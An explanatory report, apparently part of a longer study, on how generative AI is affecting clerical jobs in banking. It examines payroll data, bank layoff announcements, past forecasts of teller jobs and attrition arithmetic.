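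Customers' preference for people is probably the weakest of these protections. Alibaba's customers gave the AI agent lower ratings, but the company extended it to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. Bank customers have also given up human service for a convenient enough alternative, as when they moved from the counter to their phones.

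## What has happened to clerical jobs in finance since generative AI arrived?

Employment records show no wave of layoffs among clerks in the more than three years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But employers have been hiring fewer young people into the kinds of jobs clerks do, and the number of customer service representatives is falling. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, because clerical work was already declining and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Banks have announced thousands of job cuts and mentioned AI, but they seldom say how many clerks are affected.

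### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release for workers of different ages. The most exposed group includes tellers, bookkeepers, customer service representatives, insurance claims clerks and general office clerks, along with better-paid workers such as accountants and software developers.

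Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is little sign of general displacement, except among the youngest workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

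Customer service follows the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, reports clear declines in employment among representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth in every older group. About 65 percent of the women in the sample worked in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI, compared with about 51 percent of the men. In the most exposed group, employment of young women has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT came out, and employment of young men by 2.5 percent.

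### Fewer new hires

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, so the difference in employment between the two groups came from hiring.

If a hypothetical call center has 100 young agents, 30 leave in a year, and it hires 27 replacements, it shrinks by 3 percent without laying anyone off. The three people who would otherwise have been hired lose out, and they may never know it. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly the same percentage each year. Cabot Bank cut its exceptions department in the same way in the 1990s.

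A bank that relies on attrition to cut staff will also take longer than it would have a few years ago, because departures have fallen for workers of every age since 2022.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same firm, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises after inflation, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. The payroll data cover only base pay, not bonuses, commissions or overtime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that the two effects in Autor and Thompson's theory may be canceling out, with AI taking the simple tasks from some jobs and the expert tasks from others. Bookkeepers' pay rose over 38 years, so three and a half years may be too short to show which effect is stronger in clerical work.

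### Does it matter whether AI does the task or helps with it?

Anthropic publishes an index of what people use its AI model Claude for. The index matches conversations to the tasks in each occupation and sorts them into two main kinds. In automating conversations, the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document. In assisting conversations, the user works with the AI, for instance by asking for a draft and then improving it.

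Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these measures with changes in employment. Where the automating share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Where the assisting share was higher, employment growth was not measurably different for young workers and was about 2 points faster for people aged 41 to 49.

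Receptionists and customer service representatives are among the occupations with the highest automating shares. Tellers are among those with the lowest assisting shares, but that may only be because people seldom ask Claude about tellers' work.

The index is an indirect measure because it records what people ask one AI model, not what employers did with their staff. Someone who asks Claude to write a letter to a bank could raise the score for a clerical task even if no bank had automated anything. Later editions include use by companies' own software, which is closer to what a bank would do, and the results for young workers were similar.

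AI might affect beginners most partly because they rely on written knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower job growth among young workers in occupations that depend on documented knowledge, and faster job growth among experienced workers in occupations that depend on practice. In a bank, documented knowledge would include the fee schedule and the rules on stop payments, while knowledge gained through practice would include the understanding of a check's whole path that Cabot's managers found so hard to teach. The result for documented knowledge disappears when the researchers account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, so degrees could explain it instead.

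### What the government's counts add

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey covers far more firms than ADP's data but does not separate workers by age. It counted 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than in May 2024, a 4.8 percent decline. Some of the decline probably happened before May 2024, because the survey pools three years of responses.

This result is worse than the payroll study's, in which only the number of representatives under 31 fell. The payroll results may be more favorable because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business and kept using ADP throughout. Total employment at those firms grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for all American employers outside farming. Firms that closed a call center and hired a contractor would also look different in the two sources.

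The economist Gad Levanon has found that clerical jobs are shrinking while professional jobs that are also highly exposed to AI are growing, so exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. This pattern fits Anthropic's distinction between uses of AI that automate work and uses that assist workers, but it also fits the decline in clerical work's share of employment, which was under way decades before generative AI.

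A turning point is hard to find in teller employment. The number of tellers has fallen faster since 2020, but branch closures and phone banking can explain that without AI. A separate count of full-time tellers, from household surveys, has risen since 2022. That count is too erratic to prove a recovery, but it is not evidence that generative AI has sped up the loss of teller jobs.

### What else could explain the decline?

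Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revised paper. Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many other ways, and several things changed in the economy at about the same time.

Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, which boomed during the pandemic while other work stopped. Among young workers, the most exposed group gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it had lost that gain, and it has since lost about 17 points more.

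Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it would have stopped at the old level. This is a good argument that the pandemic isn't the whole explanation, but the speed of the decline suggests that AI isn't either. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 and 17 points between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 5 points a year in both periods. On these rounded figures, it did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. AI may have begun to drive the decline just as the effect of the pandemic ran out, but a single trend that began before ChatGPT would look the same. Frank and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

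The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding cut hiring first, which hurts people just starting work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Adjusting for this barely changed the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI, which was 17.8 points instead of 17.9.

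The estimates they used come from the years before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make or build things, such as construction, so they could miss what happened in lending. When mortgage rates rise, fewer homeowners refinance and banks need fewer loan clerks. A bank that hired no young loan clerks in 2023 would look the same in the payroll data whether it was short of borrowers or had bought new software.

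People in exposed jobs are more likely to have degrees, so anything that hurt recent graduates would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from about 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms it fell from 19 points to 6, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They note that this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, if AI is best at the work people learn to do at college.

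This objection is weaker for clerks. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, a split visible among workers up to age 30. Most clerical work is in this group, since about 23 percent of clerical workers had a degree in 2018. Experience may also protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

Even among jobs the study classifies as impossible to do from home, such as those of tellers, bookkeepers, file clerks and receptionists, employment of young people grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is some evidence against the view of some economists that young people lost out because employers don't want to train beginners remotely, or because work that can be done from home can also go abroad.

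National surveys also show a smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, employment of young workers grew about 2 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The payroll data show a 13-point gap for the same period. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial firms, with a gap of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. This gives some reassurance about the payroll data for banks, though the category also includes software companies, law firms and consultants.

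The gap is also widest in the states where people use Claude most. In those states, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent. The states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies, but the decline remains in national figures that exclude such companies.

There is strong evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, at least in large firms and in finance and similar industries. The evidence that AI is the reason is moderate for the last two years and poor before that. In an earlier update, the same researchers controlled for as many other influences as they could and found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier losses mostly to causes other than AI.

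### Why did a Danish study find almost nothing?

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) reached a very different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support staff, accountants and financial advisers. They linked the answers to official records of the workers' pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not.

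Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

Such a small saving could hardly have changed staffing much. If each clerk saved 3 percent of their time, a bank would need about 33 clerks to free up one full-time post, and it would also have to combine the saved minutes into one job.

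The study separates the effect of AI from other causes better than the payroll research does, because it identifies who used the technology. But it ends in 2024, while the payroll gap kept widening into 2026. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mostly helped people write and look things up, and agents that can handle a customer's request from beginning to end came later. Records of what existing workers earned also leave out young people whom firms decided not to hire, which is where the American data show most of the change. Both studies could therefore be right.

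### What have banks announced?

Banks' announcements of job cuts are harder to interpret than payroll records. A single figure may combine cuts planned over several years with cuts already made, layoffs with unfilled vacancies, and clerks with programmers and managers.

The table lists some of the best-known plans. Much of it comes from 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), a Chinese news article about Standard Chartered that also covers other banks.

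| Bank | Size of the cut | Timetable | Which jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000, or 5% of staff | By the end of 2026, with 1,000 gone by June | Support functions, including developers, as well as other staff |
| Standard Chartered | More than 15% of corporate-function jobs | By 2030 | Back-office staff, especially in India, Malaysia and Poland |
| Citigroup | 20,000 | By the end of 2026 | Across the bank |
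| DBS | About 10% of staff | Three years from 2025 | Temporary and contract staff |
| HSBC (press reports) | 70% of financial advisers in UK wealth management | Not given | Advisers, managers and specialists |

None of these banks is mainly targeting clerks, except perhaps Standard Chartered. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) attributes the HSBC plan to a Bloomberg report. The plan would affect people who earn far more than tellers.

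### Barclays and the "icing on the cake"

Barclays announced on October 22, 2026, that it was cutting 5,000 jobs as it turned to AI and other technology to become more efficient, according to Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026). The bank had already cut 1,000 of those jobs in the first half of the year.

In the bank's results speech, the finance director, Anna Cross, said that about 60 percent of its restructuring actions were in support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). Some reports described this as 60 percent of the job cuts, but the two may differ, since one action might eliminate five jobs and another 500. Even if 60 percent of the cuts, or 3,000 jobs, were in support functions, the speech does not give separate figures for developers and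 clerks.

Clerks' pay seems to account for only a small part of the savings Barclays expects. The bank expects the program to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, which is more than £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs and many times what a clerk is paid. Either most of the savings come from something other than cutting these jobs, or many of the jobs are highly paid.

Cross said that better technology for customers had reduced calls to the bank by 10 percent in a year, and that the staff who answered the remaining calls had become more productive. The number of employees per branch had also fallen by about 10 percent. These losses look much like those among American tellers since 2010, as customers did more for themselves.

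Barclays's chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, does not present AI as the main cause. He listed standardized data, newer systems and simpler processes, and said that "AI is the icing on the cake, not the cake". Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, because the bank was also reducing costs in other ways. The union Unite called the technology an excuse to get rid of loyal staff.

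The bank's history supports these doubts. Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, according to Fortune (2024), when generative AI was too new to have replaced many bank staff. Finextra reported on 900 of the British cuts late that year, and a Barclays spokesperson was already citing better "technology and automation capabilities" and fewer layers of management. AI may let Barclays cut more jobs, or cut them faster, than it otherwise would, but the bank was cutting at this rate without it.

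### Standard Chartered's 25,000 replaced jobs

In May, Standard Chartered announced a plan to cut more than 7,000 jobs, according to Mawson, or more than 8,000, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Why StanChart’s 'lower-value human' layoffs became a PR problem*. The chief executive, Bill Winters, said the bank would in some cases replace "lower-value human capital" with investment. He later apologized, and Hong Kong's banking regulator asked whether the bank was using AI as a cover for layoffs.

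In November, Winters gave a more reassuring account. He said the bank had about 100,000 employees, roughly as many as when he arrived 11 years earlier. In between, it had eliminated about 25,000 jobs through automation and created a similar number of others.

That is about 2,300 automated jobs a year, compared with about 2,000 a year under the new plan, which would eliminate 8,000 over roughly four years. The new plan covers only corporate functions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Automation on this scale would not be new for the bank, but failing to replace the jobs would be, and the bank has not said how many new ones it will create. In August it expected to add jobs at its technology and operations centers in India, which employ about 22,000 people, according to Business Standard's *Standard Chartered expects India tech hub roles to grow as AI expands* (2026). Two of those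 centers, in Chennai and Bangalore, are also among the places where the cuts will probably be largest. The bank could do both by hiring engineers in the same cities where it cuts clerical jobs.

Stable total employment therefore doesn't mean that the 25,000 people kept their jobs. Winters said the bank was happy to retrain staff but could attract new people if they left. He did not say how many of the new jobs went to people whose old jobs had disappeared. Cabot gave some of its better jobs to newcomers.

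### Layoffs, attrition and plans that came before AI

The Singapore bank DBS said in February 2025 that about 4,000 temporary and contract jobs would disappear over three years as projects ended, and that permanent employees would not be affected. News coverage has often described this as the first mass layoff caused by AI at a big Asian bank. Contract workers who don't get another contract still lose their income, but they seldom appear in counts of layoffs.

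Standard Chartered could also make much of its cut through ordinary departures. Fifteen percent over four years is less than 4 percent a year, which departures would cover in many back offices. Barclays planned to cut 4,000 jobs in six months, so it had much less time to wait for people to leave. Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, said in October 2025 that it would make limited cuts and hire more slowly as part of its AI program, and gave no number.

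Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 jobs is a poor measure of AI's effect for a different reason. The bank announced the target in January 2024, before it could know how much AI would do, as part of a reorganization meant to remove layers of management and raise profits. It has since adopted AI widely, which may help it reach the target.

National counts of layoffs have the same weakness. The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to September 2026, employers in all industries cited AI for 120,136 of 573,195 cuts, or 21 percent, more than any other reason. In September, the share was 9 percent. These figures count announcements, some of which cover several years, and an employer may prefer to blame AI than admit that business is weak.

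Surveys of actual staff cuts give a lower estimate. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's staff over the following year. A year later, 14 percent reported that it had.

Unannounced job losses can also be much larger than announced ones. American employers cut an average of about 19,000 teller jobs a year between 2020 and 2025, almost four times the number Barclays announced for its staff worldwide. Employers made most of those cuts one branch or one vacancy at a time, without announcing them.

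### A bank that changed its mind

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would eliminate 45 call-center jobs because a new AI voice system was answering some of its customers. The bank said the system had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

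The bank reversed its decision in August. It admitted that it had not properly considered how much work there was, apologized to the 45 people and let them keep their jobs if they wanted to. One small case cannot show how often banks make this mistake. But a call center records every call, so it should be one of the easiest places in a bank to measure how much work AI has taken over.

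## How accurate were past forecasts of bank jobs, and what do the precedents imply now?

Commonwealth Bank misjudged the workload of 45 people and had to admit it the following month. Forecasts of bank jobs over ten or fifteen years have also had the numbers wrong, usually by a wide margin. Several were right about the direction but badly wrong about the date, and others assumed that whatever had survived so far would last.

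### Tellers: early by decades

In the most often quoted forecast, the New York Times supposedly reported in 1973 that ATMs would replace up to 75 percent of tellers. The claim now circulates second-hand. The financial software company MX (2020), for example, quotes only the words "up to 75 percent" and gives no headline, named forecaster or deadline. Without a deadline, we can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or just early.

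The forecast of a 75 percent fall in teller jobs was certainly early. The country had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and 329,480 in 2025, so there are still slightly more than before ATMs. Because the population grew by about two-thirds in that time, there are roughly a third fewer tellers per resident. The number of tellers has fallen 46 percent since its 2007 peak, but after half a century neither decline is close to 75 percent.

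In 1973 there were hardly any machines that could replace bank workers. Three years later, the San Francisco Fed (1976) cited an industry estimate that about 1,000 financial institutions had installed 4,000 automated banking machines. A quarter of these were not full ATMs, and most of that quarter could only hand out cash.

Don Wetzel, who planned an early ATM at the company Docutel, made a more careful prediction. According to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*, he recalled in 1995 telling colleagues that a machine could perform at least 90 percent of a teller's transactions. His prediction was about tasks, and the ATM did take over the most common ones. But customers had to want to use it. In the 1980s, bankers told the Los Angeles Times that many new users forgot their codes and went back to the teller (*Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers' Aversion to ATMs*).

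### The supermarket branch

*Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (Radecki 1997), a New York Fed article, shows the arithmetic behind its forecast, which makes the forecast easier to check. Large banks were replacing ordinary branches with small supermarket counters, which needed about six full-time staff instead of twelve. Wells Fargo planned to turn 1,000 traditional branches in California into 250 traditional and 250 supermarket ones. At those staffing levels, 12,000 jobs would become 4,500, a fall of 62 percent. Radecki estimated that such a plan would probably cut branch jobs by about half.

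Banks were also moving customers' questions to phone centers, but these would have employed few of the people leaving branches. KeyCorp had 1,300 branches, but its phone centers employed only 609 people, about as many as worked in 51 branches.

Radecki then estimated that New York State's commercial banks could lose up to a tenth of their 208,000 jobs. It isn't obvious how this follows from the rest, because if half the staff work in retail banking and half of those jobs go, the loss is a quarter. Radecki didn't explain the lower estimate, which may reflect how many New York bank employees work outside retail banking.

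Radecki's forecast looked wrong for about ten years, as banks added both branches and tellers, but then both numbers fell. Radecki was right that branches were expensive and that customers would accept a remote substitute. That substitute turned out to be an app, which few people expected in 1997, rather than a call to a phone center.

### Forecasts that assumed survival

The Federal Reserve's projection for checks was wrong in the opposite direction. Autor and colleagues quoted the Fed in 2002 as projecting that check volume would grow by 1 percent a year for 15 years. Starting from the 41.9 billion checks of 2000, that would have meant about 48.6 billion in 2015, but Americans wrote 17 billion, 65 percent fewer. Volume had been falling since the mid-1990s, though the Fed may not have had the counts to show it when it made the projection.

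Even after the Fed accepted that checks were declining, it underestimated how fast. In late 2003 it expected its own check volume to fall 9 percent in 2004. By autumn 2004 it expected a drop of 10 to 11 percent that year and 13 to 15 percent in 2005, according to American Banker's *ARC, Not Check 21, Cited in Fed's Check Decline* (2004).

In 1965, Fed official George Mitchell predicted that checks would largely be gone within a few years, which was about forty years too early. The Fed later missed the decline when it had already begun. Early failures like Mitchell's may have taught people to distrust any forecast of decline.

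By 2016 the ATM had become the standard evidence that automation need not destroy jobs, and Bessen wrote that it "may be more a representative example than an exception". This was mainly a claim about the past, and Bessen allowed that future AI might automate whole jobs. The claim quickly failed as a guide to teller jobs because employers had already been cutting them for nine years.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 rating of loan officers as fully automatable was wrong in a different way. They judged 70 occupations, including loan officers, with a group of machine learning researchers. Software could already make many lending decisions well, but it could not do the rest of the job.

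### How good are the official projections?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluates its own ten-year projections. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 77 percent of occupational groups for 2012 to 2022. The rate was 86 percent for 2014 to 2024. For individual occupations, it was 78 percent for 2008 to 2018. These scores are less impressive than they look because most occupations grow in a normal decade, so always predicting growth would also have been right quite often.

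Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau understates shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Changes in technology caused the largest errors. For example, the Bureau projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but it grew by 553 percent.

MX cites a Bureau estimate that the number of tellers would fall 12 percent by 2028. If that ten-year projection began in 2018, it started from about 450,000 jobs, a figure interpolated from the 2011 and 2020 employer surveys. By 2025 the number had fallen about 27 percent from that level, more than twice the projected drop with three years still to run. The drop since May 2020 alone was 22 percent.

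The record of past forecasts gives some reason to trust an official projection that a clerical job will shrink, but very little reason to trust the percentage it predicts.

### What forecasters expect now

In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projected that total US employment would grow 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, the largest loss of any major group. Within that group, it expects employment to fall by 7 percent for financial clerks and 13 percent for tellers. It also expects 5 percent fewer customer service representatives, a loss of 141,800 jobs, according to TechInformed.

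The Bureau's projection implies that teller jobs will fall by about 1.4 percent a year, but they have fallen by 4.9 percent a year since 2020. For the projection to be right, the decline would have to slow by more than two-thirds just as AI starts to affect tellers' work.

AI plays little part in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' teller projection. The Bureau explains the projection by citing phone deposits, video kiosks and better ATMs, all of which existed before ChatGPT. The Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that its staff researched language models and agents, but that it generally adjusts its numbers only "where there is convincing evidence for a change".

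Two assumptions behind the projections matter more than any single adjustment. The Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and admits that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would show more output and the same number of jobs. The projections therefore cannot be used to predict mass displacement, because the Bureau rules it out at the start. This is a defensible baseline, and the Bureau says it is describing a scenario, not making a forecast.

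Bank analysts expect more. Morgan Stanley estimated that 35 large European banks would lose 200,000 jobs, or 10 percent of their staff, by 2030. Bloomberg predicted that banks worldwide would lose up to 200,000 jobs in three to five years. Both forecasts appear in 金融界's *彭博：未来3-5年全球银行业或裁20万人，后台岗位最危险* (2026), a Chinese news report, and are easy to confuse. They can't both be right unless nearly all the losses fall in Europe.

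Norman (2026) reports in *From mild to wild* that Morgan Stanley has since doubled its forecast of job cuts, to as much as 20 percent. Over five years, a 10 percent cut is about 2 percent a year, and a 20 percent cut is a little over 4 percent. The estimates cover bankers, managers and programmers as well as clerks. The senior bankers Norman spoke to or quoted disagreed widely, and one denied that any cull was coming.

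### Applying each precedent to today's clerks

Tellers, customer service representatives and loan clerks held about 604,000 jobs at American banks and other lenders in May 2025. The table shows how many there would be in 2035 if that number changed at the rate of each precedent.

Teller jobs grew by only about 0.3 percent a year from 1985 to 2002, when banks installed most of their ATMs. Bessen's higher figure of 2.0 percent a year covers the period after 2000, when most of the machines were already in place.

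In the Bureau's projections series, the number of tellers fell from 560,000 in 2010 to 339,200 in 2025, or 3.3 percent a year. People sometimes start from a round 600,000 instead, which gives 3.7 percent, but that figure is closer to the 2007 peak.

Cabot Bank's exceptions department went from 650 clerks to 470 for the same workload in about two years. That is a decline of 15 percent a year, but it came from one reorganization and one new system. The table therefore includes two cases, one with a single saving spread over the decade and one in which banks keep up the 15 percent pace for ten years. The Bureau's row uses its separate projections for tellers and customer service representatives, and its figure for financial clerks as a stand-in for loan clerks.

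| Precedent | Change per year | Jobs in 2035 | Change from 604,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers after 2000 (Bessen) | +2.0% | 736,000 | +132,000 |
| Tellers, 1985–2002 | +0.3% | 623,000 | +19,000 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics projection | −1.0% | 545,000 | −59,000 |
| Cabot's saving, once in ten years | −3.2% | 436,000 | −167,000 |
| Tellers, 2010–2025 | −3.3% | 432,000 | −171,000 |
| Tellers, 2020–2025 | −4.9% | 365,000 | −238,000 |
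| Cabot's saving, repeated every two years | −15% | 119,000 | −484,000 |

The top and bottom rows are the least believable. The growth Bessen found had disappeared by 2013, and no bank has shown that it can repeat Cabot's saving five times in a row. The Bureau's row probably understates the loss, given its record of forecasting teller jobs. That leaves a loss of between 60,000 and 240,000 jobs.

Most of the spread comes from assumptions about the amount of work. Machines saved tellers' labor both before and after 2007, and the difference was that customers stopped coming in after 2007. One Cabot-sized saving across all these jobs would mean banks needed 38 percent more work within the decade to keep everybody busy. That is hard to imagine when apps are reducing visits and calls, although a long refinancing boom could create enough work for loan clerks.

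The effect on jobs also depends on whether AI saves labor once or repeatedly. Check imaging was a single product, and further gains came slowly after it arrived. The AI agents that banks are testing have improved a great deal within a year, which makes second and third rounds of savings more likely than they were at Cabot. Nobody has data on this yet, so the 15 percent row is included mainly to show how much the results depend on repeated savings.

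The third assumption is that all three jobs will change at the same rate. Tellers make up just over half of the 604,000, and a rate driven by branch closures is a poor basis for forecasting loan clerk jobs. The total also leaves out bookkeepers, general office clerks and everyone who works for an insurer.

### When would banks have to lay people off?

A bank can shrink without layoffs as long as its staff leave at least as fast as the jobs disappear. The Bureau expects 26,800 teller openings a year, equal to about 8 percent of tellers, all to replace people who leave the occupation. If that figure already excludes the roughly 4,500 jobs a year that banks won't refill, the departure rate is nearer 10 percent.

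Every rate in the table except the last is well below 8 percent, so if 8 percent of staff leave each year, banks could in principle manage all of those losses through attrition. People looking for work would then find fewer openings. At the 2010–2025 teller rate, banks would hire about 41 percent fewer clerks than they need to keep numbers level, and at the rate since 2020, about 61 percent fewer. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reports that banks are already freezing hiring in some areas as they use more AI.

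Banks have to lay people off when they cut jobs faster than staff leave on their own. The next table shows how long a bank would need to make a cut of a given size if it stopped all hiring and dismissed nobody.

| Size of cut | 8% leave each year | 10% leave each year | 30% leave each year (Cabot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 28% | 3.9 years | 3.1 years | 11 months |
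| 50% | 8.3 years | 6.6 years | 1.9 years |

Cabot avoided layoffs because its turnover was high, as Autor and colleagues note. If its workers had left only as often as tellers do today, cutting 28 percent of jobs in two years would have required layoffs. If banks cut all 604,000 jobs at Cabot's pace, they would eliminate about 90,000 in the first year, while 48,000 to 60,000 people would leave voluntarily. Banks would have to lay off the other 30,000 to 42,000.

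The 30 percent column is too optimistic for banks today. Cabot's turnover included clerks who left for similar jobs at other employers, whereas the Bureau counts only those who leave the occupation. A single bank can rely on the higher figure, but the whole industry can't, because a clerk who moves from one bank to another still needs a job there. If every bank freezes hiring at once, those moves stop, and each bank's turnover drops toward the Bureau's rate. Departures from American employers have slowed since 2022.

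Barclays had already cut 1,000 jobs when it said in late October that it would cut another 4,000, about 4 percent of its staff, before the end of the year. MarketWatch's *Why a global bank is slashing thousands of jobs* (2026) links the program to AI doing back-office tasks. If Barclays's staff leave about as often as American tellers do, about 1.5 percent would leave in those ten weeks. Attrition would then cover well under half of the cut, even if the bank filled none of the vacancies.

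National averages also don't show where the vacancies are. Suppose AI halves the work at a bank's 200-person phone center within two years (these numbers are invented). If 8 percent of the staff left each year, 31 people would leave over that time, and the bank would have to move or dismiss another 69, even if it was short of staff in another city. At Cabot's turnover, 102 would have left and nobody would have lost a job.
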